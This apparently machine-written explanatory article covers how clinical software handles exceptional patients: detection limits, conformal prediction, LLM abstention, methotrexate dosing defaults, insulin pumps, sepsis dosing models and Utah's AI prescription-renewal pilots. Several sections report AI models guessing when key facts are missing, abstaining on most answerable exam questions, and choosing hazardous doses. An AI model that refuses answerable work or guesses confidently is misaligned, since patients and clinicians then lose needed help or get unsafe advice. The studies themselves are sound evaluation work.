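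Detectors recognised patients from a different database almost perfectly, but performed close to chance on patients from the same database whose ages differed from those in the training data. These figures overstate what a hospital could expect, because it would have to choose one method in advance, and the best method varied from test to test. The tests also excluded patients with missing values, so the results do not show how the detectors would perform on incomplete records. Newer detectors may do better, but between 2020 and 2023 detection improved mainly for patients who were very different from the training data.

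Exceptions to a treatment rule are often among the harder cases to detect. A patient with a dangerous drug interaction is similar in blood pressure, age and laboratory results to other patients in the hospital, and may differ only in one entry on the drug list.

#### Unusual patients and wrong answers

Failing to detect a group is harmless if the model works well for that group. A 69-year-old is not very different from a 71-year-old, and a model trained on patients over 70 might predict the younger patient's risk correctly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that such overlap between groups may partly explain the poor scores.

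In tests by Ulmer and colleagues, the detectors were barely better than guessing at picking out emergency admissions from the Boston hospital. The models were also much worse at predicting which of these patients would die, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. A hospital with such patients would therefore get poor predictions with little warning. The best detectors easily distinguished patients from the two databases, but models trained on one database predicted deaths well in the other. Most of those flags would therefore have been unnecessary.

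*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same distinction for software that outlines organs and tumours on scans. A score for how unusual a scan is does not give the probability that the outline is wrong. Software that relied on it would interrupt doctors over strange but easy scans and let through confident errors on scans that look familiar. Zhu argues this without measuring it, but the results for emergency admissions and for the two databases are examples of both problems. Because true exceptions are rare, unnecessary flags would also far outnumber useful ones.

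### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The hospital chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, say 95% of the time, and the method sets its threshold accordingly. It works with any model that gives a probability for each answer.

The hospital first collects calibration patients, whose true diagnoses it knows and whom it did not use for training. Suppose that there are 99. For each one, the software calculates a score:

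score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis

A patient has a score of 0.1 if the model gave their true diagnosis a probability of 90%, and 0.95 if it gave 5%, so a higher score means the model did worse on that patient. The software sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as its threshold, called a quantile. For a new patient, it includes every diagnosis whose score would be at or below that threshold.

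Suppose that the threshold is 0.85 and that a new patient has chest pain:

| Possible diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 70% | 0.30 | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | 22% | 0.78 | Yes |
| Tear in the aorta | 8% | 0.92 | No |

The set contains the first two diagnoses. A set with one member indicates that the model is confident, and a larger set indicates that it is not. A hospital could therefore configure the software to abstain, which means explicitly giving no recommendation, whenever the set has more than one member.

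The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The probability that it falls in the lowest 95 is therefore at least 95%, and whenever it does, the set includes the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model produces larger sets.

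The 95% is an average over patients, however. If 1,000 patients include five exceptions, the results could look like this:

| | Patients | Right answer in the set | Right answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patients | 995 | 950 | 45 |
| Exceptions | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

Coverage is exactly 95%, but the method has missed all five exceptions. For the patient with chest pain, it omitted the most important diagnosis, a torn aorta. Blood thinners are a usual treatment for the first two conditions but can be fatal with a torn aorta. The method counts that miss the same as any other, so a hospital that wanted to protect such patients would have to set a much stricter target, which would add unlikely diagnoses to every patient's set.

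#### When the guarantee fails

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration patients and the new patient could swap places without changing the probabilities. This assumption fails if the hospital opens a cancer ward, changes how it measures a laboratory value, or starts seeing patients with a new disease. The true coverage can then fall below 95% without any visible sign. Rare exceptions don't break the assumption if they are as rare among the calibration patients as among new ones. The guarantee then still holds, but the 5% of misses it permits can include every one of these rare patients.

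Conformal prediction also inherits the model's overconfidence. With the lactate value of 40, the prediction set would contain only "death", as it would for a patient whose data justified high confidence.

Group-wise coverage partly solves this problem. The hospital calculates a separate threshold for each group, such as patients with kidney disease, so that the overall average no longer hides misses in that group. This works only for groups that the record identifies, and each group needs enough calibration patients. For 95% coverage the minimum is 19, because with fewer the method has to include every possible answer. If a group makes up 0.5% of patients, the hospital would need about 3,800 calibration patients to get 19 from that group. Even then, the threshold would be the highest score in the group, so one unusual patient could determine it.

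Within the group, the guarantee again holds only on average. A threshold for patients with kidney disease can hide patients with a rare kidney disease, just as the overall threshold hid the five exceptions. The hospital could divide the group further, but only by characteristics that someone has thought of and recorded.

### Language models that can decline to answer

LLMs can abstain in words, without a separate detector, if they recognise that a question cannot be answered safely. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* with about 2,000 medical exam questions. They added an option to abstain and had another LLM remove the most informative fact from each question. They also used conformal prediction to measure the models' uncertainty.

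Annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and considered abstention appropriate for 38. The models, all from the Qwen family, abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11. With so few questions, the true rate behind the 13% could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 28%, but even at 28% the models would be answering most of the questions they should decline.

The larger results show two different faults. When asked to reason step by step about questions from the MedQA benchmark, Microsoft's phi-4 abstained on 3% of the complete questions and 7% of those with a fact removed, while its wrong answers rose from 32% to 43%. It mostly guessed when it lacked information. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 60% of the complete questions and 71% of the altered ones, although it had answered 53% of the complete questions correctly when it didn't have the option to abstain. Abstaining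 so often would be a nuisance to doctors, and it was a poor indication of whether a fact was missing.

Across the models, adding an option to abstain enlarged the conformal sets more than removing the key fact did. Machcha and colleagues take this as a sign that the option makes models more aware of their uncertainty. But some of the growth may be automatic, because the extra option gives each set one more possible member. The models were prompted to select the correct answer but not told when to abstain, so clearer instructions might improve the results. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

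The models in that study are now old, but *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) cites a benchmark that Cocchieri and colleagues presented in July 2026, on which LLMs still often answered when they could have abstained.

#### Decide, ask or defer

Yang and Wu object that "abstain" combines two situations that call for different actions. A doctor who lacks a fact can often get it by asking the patient, but other cases need a clinician's judgment whatever the patient answers. They therefore gave models three options: decide on a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer the decision to a clinician. After asking, the model had to decide or defer.

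One study used 50 cases built from a synthetic dataset and presented each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its facts, which made 200 situations. The models were not told how much was missing. In 137 of the 200 situations, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action. Even with 100% of the facts, Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. The models ran with different settings, which may account for some of the disagreement. Still, a hospital that switched models could change how often its software asks questions or calls for help without changing any rules.

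For Qwen, Yang and Wu also compared the three options with a choice between deciding and abstaining:

| Outcome in 200 situations | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The additional option reduced the number of correct diagnoses from 105 to 78, but the number of wrong ones only from 32 to 30. More individual results changed than these totals show. Of the 32 wrong diagnoses, 13 became deferrals and one became correct. But 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses were lost, and at least 12 of the 30 wrong diagnoses made with the option were new.

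Asking did not clearly make Qwen more accurate either. In the 105 situations where it asked and a fact was still available, Yang and Wu compared the fact it chose with one picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time with its chosen fact and 57% with the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. Of these diagnoses, 65% were right with the chosen fact and 67% with the random one. The extra information may have led Qwen to diagnose more often without making its diagnoses more accurate.

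These results do not show that asking is useless. Qwen could ask only one question, and a doctor would usually ask several. The dataset gives the correct diagnosis but not the correct action, so some of the 43 lost diagnoses may have been lucky guesses that a careful doctor would also have withheld.

Software can also search for medical knowledge instead of facts about the patient. Yang and Wu describe an earlier system, i-MedRAG, that writes follow-up queries to medical references over several rounds before it answers. While asking the patient might reveal an unrecorded penicillin allergy, searching the literature might reveal that carvedilol is a beta blocker, even if no rule in the hospital's software mentions it.

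### Which exceptions the signals can reach

| Warning sign | Unrecorded exception | Unencoded exception | Unknown exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Seldom, because the patient looks ordinary without the missing fact | Only if the recorded facts point to more than one answer | Only if the recorded facts point to more than one answer |
| Distance from the training data | Seldom, unless other values are unusual too | Possible if the exception makes the recorded values unusual | Possible if the exception makes the recorded values unusual |
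| Missing or contradictory inputs | Yes, if the software checks for the fact that its rule needs | Only if the exception makes recorded facts contradict each other | Only if the exception makes recorded facts contradict each other |

Checking for missing inputs is the simplest and most dependable of these methods for detecting unrecorded exceptions. An empty allergy field is easy to spot, and it matters because the system already has a penicillin rule. The check cannot find an unencoded exception, because the software has no field for a fact that its developers left out.

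Distance can help detect an unencoded exception if the detector uses more of the record than the rule does. In Stone's case, the rule received only the wrong conclusion that the patient was not on a beta blocker. A detector that compared the whole drug list with past prescriptions could have flagged carvedilol and atenolol because very few patients take them together, even without information about why the combination is rare. But it would also flag many rare combinations that are safe, and it would miss a dangerous one that doctors often prescribe.

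Measuring a patient's distance from earlier patients is also the main hope for detecting an unknown exception, since no one can write a rule for it. A new disease might produce a combination of symptoms and laboratory results that no earlier patient had. But neither distance nor an ensemble of models could have identified the patients at risk from abacavir, because their records looked ordinary before treatment.

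This limit applies to every method that works from the recorded inputs. If two patients have identical inputs, a detector gives them the same score, even if the standard dose would cure one and kill the other. The first recorded fact that set the man with tonsil cancer apart was his vomiting, which began when the fluorouracil was already in his body.

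## Choosing what happens when the system cannot tell

When a check raises a doubt about a patient, the software has six main options. The table shows each one for the case where a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose allergy field is empty.

| Response | What the software does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend with stated assumptions | Recommends penicillin "assuming no allergy, none recorded" | The doctor may not read the assumption |
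| Ask for one fact | Asks whether the patient has ever reacted to penicillin | The patient may be unconscious or not know |
| Recommend a reversible first step | Suggests an unrelated antibiotic until someone has checked | The substitute may work less well |
| Abstain | States that it gives no recommendation | The doctor gets no help |
| Defer | Sends the decision to a pharmacist or senior doctor | Nobody may answer in time |
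| Block | Refuses the order until someone fills in the field | Patients who tolerate penicillin wait too |

Abstention leaves the decision with whoever is treating the patient, while deferral passes it to a particular clinician and waits for an answer. Blocking, the strongest response, uses a hard stop, which is an alert that holds up the order until the prescriber meets a condition or another person approves. Hard stops can be dangerous, and researchers ended one trial early because a hard stop had delayed treatment that patients needed.

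The right response depends partly on how severe the harm could be. If the worst result is a mild rash, the software can recommend the drug and state its assumption. If the worst result is death, a note stating the assumption is too weak a safeguard. The response also depends on whether staff can undo the treatment. They can stop a drip of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, and its effect fades within minutes, but a litre of fluid is harder to remove once given.

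The other two considerations are how long the patient can wait and whether a clinician is within reach. Let p again be the share of exceptions and H the harm the default does to one of them. If each hour of delay does harm δ to the average patient, and the clinician recognises every exception on arrival, then waiting is better than applying the default only if the clinician arrives within about

t = p·H/δ.

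Suppose 1 patient in 200 is an exception, and the default treatment raises such a patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points. Treating everyone immediately then adds 0.1 percentage points to the average risk. If every hour without treatment adds 0.5 points, the software should wait for a clinician only if one can come within 12 minutes. For a tablet that prevents heart attacks years from now, a week's delay might add only 0.01 points, and the software could wait up to ten weeks.

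### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

In septic shock, an infection lowers a patient's blood pressure so far that fluids alone cannot restore it. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The traditional treatment is at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight, followed by drugs that narrow the blood vessels (vasopressors), such as noradrenaline.

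For such a patient, the software would normally recommend the fluids, 2.1 litres for someone weighing 70 kg. But if an old note mentions heart failure, the software detects the conflict and abstains, because a failing heart may not cope with that much. If this happens at three in the morning and the nurse takes the message as a reason to wait for the morning round, the patient gets no treatment at all. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) lists lack of treatment as a separate hazard, because untreated low blood pressure leads to organ failure and death.

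"No recommendation" therefore still has a default, which is whatever happens to the patient in the meantime. A patient with a chronic illness usually spends another day on the current treatment, but this patient's blood pressure keeps falling. A better response would be to call the doctor on duty at once and suggest a small first step, such as 250 ml of fluid and a new blood pressure reading after 15 minutes. If the patient's breathing gets worse, the nurse can stop after an eighth of the usual volume.

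### Methotrexate and the daily default

Software also fills in default values on order forms, before any doubt arises. Most patients take their tablets every day, so "once daily" is a natural default for the frequency field. Prescribers accept this value by leaving it unchanged, often without making a decision.

Methotrexate is a dangerous exception. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take a low dose once a week, and a patient who takes that dose every day gets seven times the intended amount. The drug blocks the use of folic acid, which cells need to divide, so an overdose first damages tissues that renew quickly, such as bone marrow and the lining of the mouth.

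*Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* (Abouzahir, Belhouss and Benyaich, 2024) describes a woman in her forties whose dermatologist had prescribed 15 mg of methotrexate a week. After an error at the pharmacy, a nurse injected 15 mg a day. By the third injection she had blisters over much of her body and hardly any white blood cells, and she died a few weeks later. An appeals court held the dermatologist responsible because the prescription lacked clear instructions.

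*Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* (London, Frasier and colleagues, 2026) describes a 68-year-old woman who took 15 mg of methotrexate a day for five days, which caused painful mouth ulcers and then blisters. She survived. Her blood contained no measurable methotrexate when she reached hospital, although the drug stays active inside cells after it has left the blood. Software that looked for an overdose in her blood results would have classed her as safe.

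London and colleagues also cite a study of 54 patients who had taken methotrexate tablets incorrectly. Of these patients, 57% developed organ dysfunction, but nobody did who had taken less than 37.5 mg in total or had taken the drug on fewer than three consecutive days. A patient taking 15 mg a day reaches both limits on the third day. These limits come from a small group and may not hold for someone with poor kidney function, because the kidneys clear the drug.

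#### How often the error happens

*Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* (MacKenna, Curtis and colleagues, 2020) reports 21 deaths from poisoning in England and Wales between 1993 and 2017 in which methotrexate was the only drug on the death certificate. The data did not show how many of these patients had taken it daily. In a 2008 survey cited in the paper, British dermatologists recalled 49 deaths among patients on methotrexate and attributed two to daily dosing and one to a mix-up of tablet strengths. Most deaths among patients on the drug therefore probably have other causes, although doctors may not remember or recognise every error.

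Death is less rare among reported errors. Abouzahir and colleagues cite a study of four Danish registers that found 173 methotrexate errors, 9 of them fatal. Serious outcomes were more common when a hospital doctor had mistakenly prescribed the drug daily. In another study, 28 patients were admitted to hospital with low-dose methotrexate poisoning, and a quarter of them died. Both figures overstate the risk of death from an average error, because people seldom report a mistake that a pharmacist caught or a patient never noticed.

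Nobody has a reliable rate for all errors. Brühwiler, Gresch and Schwappach (2023), in *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate*, cite an American study whose algorithm found errors in 0.4% of dispensed packages. The average Swiss pharmacy dispenses 22 methotrexate packages a year. If the American rate applied there, one pharmacy would see an error about every 11 years, but all 1,844 Swiss pharmacies together would see about 160 a year. The Swiss drug authority receives reports of one to six affected patients a year. Because a single pharmacy would see errors so rarely, its staff could easily conclude that their own vigilance was enough.

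#### Proposed safeguards and their uptake

One proposal is to replace the daily default with a weekly one. A second is to require an indication, the disease being treated, and to block a daily order unless the prescriber confirms a suitable cancer treatment. A third is to use a single tablet strength, usually 2.5 mg, so that a patient on 15 mg a week always takes six tablets. If the patient also has 10 mg tablets at home and takes six of those, the dose is 60 mg.

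British guidance has long recommended prescribing only one strength of methotrexate tablet, but in 2017, according to MacKenna and colleagues, 1,689 of 7,349 English general practices (23%) gave both strengths to at least one patient. The 10 mg tablets fell from 9.1% of all methotrexate tablets in August 2010 to 3.4% in April 2018. By then most practices had stopped prescribing them, but in 66 they still made up more than half of all methotrexate tablets. Practices using Vision record software were more likely than those using EMIS to prescribe many 10 mg tablets, even after adjustment for other differences. The data do not show whether the software's settings were the cause.

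The weekly default was also far from universal. Brühwiler and colleagues surveyed Swiss pharmacists in early 2022, and about half responded, 87 from community pharmacies and 47 from hospitals.

| Safeguard | Community pharmacies | Hospital pharmacies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to staff to work very attentively | 92% | 57% |
| Interrupting alert whenever someone selects methotrexate | 34% | 12% |
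| Weekly default for at least one methotrexate product | 40% | – |
| Alert or message after someone enters a daily dose | 4% | 29% |
| No computer safeguard at all | 38% | 57% |

The most common safeguard in community pharmacies was an instruction to be careful, which fails when staff are tired or busy. An alert for every methotrexate order is little better, because most orders are correct and staff learn to click past it. An alert that appears only after someone enters a daily dose would be right far more often, but just 3 of 68 community pharmacies had one. Every type of community pharmacy software in the survey had at least one safeguard in use at some pharmacy, so technology was not the main obstacle. Actual uptake may be even lower, since pharmacists who care about safety were probably more willing to answer the survey.

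One test prescription in the survey read "2-0-0-0", which means two tablets every morning. Daily dosing is the default in this notation, which has a place for each part of the day but none for the day of the week. A doctor who uses it for methotrexate therefore has to add "weekly" separately.

None of the software safeguards would have protected London and colleagues' patient, because her prescription was weekly and she made the mistake at home. For patients like her, pharmacists can write the weekday on the package and limit the number of tablets. A 12-week supply of 15 mg doses contains 72 tablets. If the patient takes the weekly dose of six tablets every day, that supply lasts 12 days, for a total of 180 mg. A four-week supply runs out after four days and 60 mg, which is still above the 37.5 mg limit but much less dangerous. Only 3 of 83 community pharmacies limited the supply to four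 weeks.

#### When weekly is the wrong dose

Methotrexate is also a cancer drug, and London and colleagues note that some chemotherapy doses reach 12,000 mg per square metre of body surface. An established treatment for choriocarcinoma, a cancer of placental tissue, uses smaller doses on five days in a row. If the software changes "daily for five days" to "weekly", the patient receives a fifth of the course in the first week, and the cancer may grow or become resistant. Like the daily default, the weekly default suits most patients but is wrong for a few.

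A weekly default is still better outside a cancer ward. Suppose 980 of 1,000 prescriptions should be weekly and 20 daily, and prescribers overlook a wrong default 1% of the time. A daily default would lead to about 10 overdoses per 1,000 prescriptions, while a weekly default would lead to one underdose per 5,000. An underdose noticed the next day is also easier to correct, because the patient can take the missing tablets.

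Asking for the indication protects both groups, provided that the software does not use the answer to set the frequency. Children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia usually take methotrexate once a week during the long maintenance phase of treatment. A rule that changed the frequency to daily for anyone with cancer would give them seven times their intended weekly dose. A cancer indication should therefore allow a daily order, but the software should not select it automatically. The software could also leave the frequency blank and make the prescriber choose, which avoids a wrong default but does not stop a hurried doctor from choosing "daily" out of habit.

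### Abstaining for a stated reason

A doctor who sees only "no recommendation" cannot learn from it what to do next. In *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026) propose that software should sort its abstentions by cause. Their example is empiric antibiotic treatment, which doctors start before the laboratory has identified the microbe.

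The software first checks whether the input is complete and consistent. If it is, clinical rules identify possible classes of antibiotic, and a separate layer of rules can then veto them, for instance if a narrower drug would do. The result is either one class of antibiotic or an abstention, without a probability or a ranking. The same input always gives the same output, and the software may never silently fall back on a usual choice. In default logic terms, the framework treats the necessary facts as prerequisites, so a blank field stops the recommendation.

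The proposal has five categories of abstention. The examples and next steps in this table are illustrations and do not come from the framework.

| Category | Example | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | No creatinine result | Order the test |
| Unknown or unquantified risk | Recent treatment abroad, where resistance may differ | Ask an infection specialist |
| Conflicting signals | One rule requires a broad drug and another forbids it | Let a clinician decide which rule has priority |
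| Explicit exclusions | A pregnant patient, if the rules leave pregnancy out | Use another guideline |
| Conservative ambiguity | All checks passed, but doubt remains | Have a senior doctor review the case |

A hospital could also count the abstentions in each category. Many abstentions for missing creatinine would suggest that it should order the test earlier, and many for conflicting signals would suggest a fault in the rules.

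The framework is a proposal, and nobody has shown that it helps patients. Gárate and colleagues designed its evaluation around invented cases, each with an expected answer, and an abstention counts as correct if the rules call for it. As with the guideline-based prescription checker described earlier, passing such a test does not show that the rules are complete. If 12 of 20 test cases called for abstention, software that never recommended anything would still score 60%, so it helps that the framework also reports how often the software makes a recommendation.

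The framework's larger gap is that it doesn't account for time. A patient with sepsis needs antibiotics within hours, but the framework can only recommend or abstain. It could not, for example, suggest a broad-spectrum antibiotic now and a review tomorrow when the laboratory results arrive.

### Insulin pumps that adjust the dose themselves

A system that acts without approval for each step cannot handle uncertainty just by withholding advice, because it is already giving the treatment. Automated insulin delivery is the most familiar example. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a sensor that estimates blood glucose about every five minutes and a pump that delivers insulin through a thin tube, or cannula, under the skin. Software predicts glucose levels and adjusts the insulin flow.

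Several limits keep a wrong prediction from becoming a fatal dose. The software caps the rate of delivery, reduces or stops the flow when it predicts low glucose, and subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses when calculating a new one. The limits are stricter against too much insulin than too little, because low glucose can quickly cause a seizure or unconsciousness, and a sleeping patient may not notice it coming.

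If an automated insulin pump's glucose sensor fails, continuing at the last automated rate could cause low glucose that nobody notices. Stopping is also dangerous, because pumps contain only fast-acting insulin and a patient without insulin can develop ketoacidosis within hours. The pump therefore usually sounds an alarm and falls back to a modest background rate that the patient and doctor set in advance. Insulet's Omnipod 5, for instance, switches to a limited mode after about 20 minutes without sensor readings. It then delivers the lower of the rate programmed for manual use and the rate its software had calculated from the patient's recent needs.

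A blocked infusion set is harder to detect because every sensor reading is correct. If the cannula kinks at midnight while the pump is set to deliver one unit an hour, by four in the morning the pump will have logged four units, but the patient will have received none. Glucose rises, and the software responds by sending more insulin into the blocked tube. Pumps have an alarm for rising pressure, but at a low flow the pressure can take hours to build up, and it may not build up at all if the insulin leaks onto the skin.

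A blocked infusion set on an insulin pump is an unrecorded exception, so the software cannot distinguish this patient from one who ate a late meal without entering it. The best available clue is that glucose stays high although the pump has been delivering at its maximum for a long time. Systems can then sound an alarm and return control to the patient, who should test for ketones (the acids that build up without insulin), inject insulin with a pen and replace the set. Unless the patient records the injection or pauses the automation, the software may deliver more insulin without accounting for the injected dose.

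### The AI Clinician and its safety rules

Pump software adjusts one drug according to one measurement. Researchers at Imperial College London tried something more ambitious with the AI Clinician, an experimental model that suggests doses of fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the developers divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients into four-hour blocks and sorted each block into one of 750 patient states. For each state, the model learned which combination of doses was expected to give the best result.

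The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Here the reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not. It did not mark any particular dose as dangerous, so in 2022 Festor and colleagues defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often the clinicians in the records had made them.

| Hazardous decision | Times it could have occurred | Share in which clinicians made it |
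|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid: no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Clinicians made one of these hazardous decisions at 2.2% of the 984,269 points in the data. The original model would have done so 6% less often than the clinicians. Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 for each hazardous decision. The retrained model chose hazardous decisions at 1.9% of the points, 12% less often than the clinicians.

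That is a small improvement for a penalty aimed at exactly these decisions. A penalty only makes a choice less attractive, whereas a fixed limit like the one in an insulin pump would have ruled it out. The coarse sorting may also have limited the improvement, because the model gives the same advice to patients with safe and dangerous blood pressures if they share a state.

However, a fixed limit would have created its own exceptions. After some brain haemorrhages, arteries in the brain go into spasm, and doctors deliberately raise the blood pressure to keep blood flowing. Under the second rule in the table, this treatment counts as a hazard when it requires the maximum dose. Clinicians may also have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some of the untreated patients were probably receiving end-of-life care. The clinicians' high rates in the table therefore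 do not measure their mistakes, and a model with lower rates is not necessarily safer. The four rules also did not cover every hazard, and those left for later included giving fluid to patients with heart failure.

This work is now mainly of historical interest. It used old records, did not follow any patients who had received the model's advice, and studied a version that its developers never meant for use on real wards. Its method of listing hazards first and then testing against them is still useful for any system that sets doses.

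In a later study by the group, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients, with a mannequin, working monitors and an actor as the nurse. The researchers invented the AI's dosing advice and made it dangerous in two of the six cases. They asked the doctors whether they would stop each dose if the system were about to give it automatically.

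The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting those they asked a senior colleague about. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. If 10 in 1,000 of a system's doses were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would let about two of the ten through and stop about 287 safe doses. With so many interruptions, the automation would save little work. Doctors on real wards could do worse, because the unsafe doses in the study were extreme and the doctors were under no time pressure. Two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe dose changed their minds after the nurse argued for the machine.

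### Software that renews prescriptions

Prescription renewal seems safer to automate, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has taken it. Utah has waived its laws to let companies try, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The first pilot uses software from Doctronic. Patients confirm their identity and answer questions about side effects and changes in their health, and the software looks up the earlier prescription in a national pharmacy database.

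The Utah prescription-renewal pilot handles uncertainty mostly by excluding risky cases. At launch, it covered 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change the treatment. If a patient reports a complication or needs a laboratory test, the software passes the case to a doctor.

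Under the plan for Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the software would then continue alone. Early headlines described renewals without any doctor, but doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, still describes a doctor's approval as necessary before any renewal reaches the pharmacy. After the state's medical licensing board objected to the pilot, Utah kept it but removed two drugs from the list.

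Utah has published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the doctors considered 69% of those escalations appropriate. For 1,000 requests, this comes to:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wants more information or review | Total |
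|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Although agreement was 91%, the software would have renewed 65 of the 258 requests that the doctors wanted to hold back, or a quarter. Those 65 patients were not necessarily in danger, since the doctor often only wanted a laboratory result to confirm that the drug was still suitable. But the figures could also make the software look better than it is, because the doctors judged each case from information that the software had collected, so any fact it didn't ask about was missing for both. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives an example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, which would lead a doctor to consider whether the drug was the cause.

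The planned 250 reviews per class are also too few to rule out rare harm. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Renewing a prescription also does not correct an earlier error in it. If the original reads "daily" instead of "weekly", software that copies it repeats the overdose.

Refusing a renewal has its own risk, because a patient who runs out of a blood pressure drug may go untreated. When only a routine test is missing, a 30-day renewal with a request for the test could be a sensible first step. It would be a poor choice if the missing test checks whether the drug is damaging the patient's kidneys.

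By October 2026, Utah had pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). August AI will renew long-term drugs for stable adults, with exclusions similar to Doctronic's. Its software also screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Prescribers will approve each renewal at first, and in later phases will review renewals only afterwards.

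Nolla's app goes further and writes first prescriptions, but only for eight acne treatments applied to the skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the review schedule. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% once a month. Late review is easier to defend for a cream whose likely side effects are redness and dry skin, because the patient can stop using it. A patient who took a weekly methotrexate dose every day could pass the 37.5 mg limit on the third day, before even a weekly review.

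## Designing alerts and overrides

Software usually uses an alert to pass a doubtful case to a clinician. The alert has to reach someone who can act on it in time, and that person has to read it. The alert can also be wrong, so the clinician needs a way to override it.

### The parts of an alert

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an alert with primary care doctors at 15 American clinics and describe it in unusual detail in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*. For patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, the alert recommended starting or increasing a blood pressure drug, often an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker (ARB), both of which also protect the kidneys.

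| Part | What it settles | In the kidney disease alert |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the check | The doctor opens the patient's chart |
| Patient-specific filter | Which patients it covers | Laboratory values that indicate kidney disease, and a systolic pressure above 140 at this visit and at least once in the past two years |
| Severity tier | How forcefully it appears | It interrupts, and the doctor must respond |
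| Timing | When it appears in the clinician's work | At the start of the visit |
| Recipient | Who sees it | The primary care doctor |
| Options offered | What the recipient can do | Accept pre-selected orders, postpone to the next visit, or override |
| Reason for override | What the recipient must explain | One of four set reasons, or "other" with an optional comment |

The filter also determined which drug the alert suggested. If a patient was taking neither an ACE inhibitor nor an ARB, the alert suggested the ACE inhibitor lisinopril. If the record listed an allergy to ACE inhibitors, the alert suggested the ARB losartan instead.

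A mistake in any of these parts can make a correct recommendation useless. The designers had the alert appear when a doctor opened the chart, because that was the only step all the doctors shared at which they could still prescribe. One doctor replied that this was too early because they hadn't met the patient yet. Others wrote that a specialist was managing the patient's blood pressure, so the alert had gone to the wrong person.

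Samal and colleagues call their alert a hard stop because doctors had to respond before they could continue. But any response was enough, so the alert was much weaker than a hard stop that blocks an order until a second person approves it.

### Override rates and patient harm

The doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 kidney disease alerts (59.6%) and postponed another 182 (14.6%). Such figures are normal. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) cites an older review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that rates above 90% still occur, and *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* found in 2020 that override rates were as high as a decade earlier.

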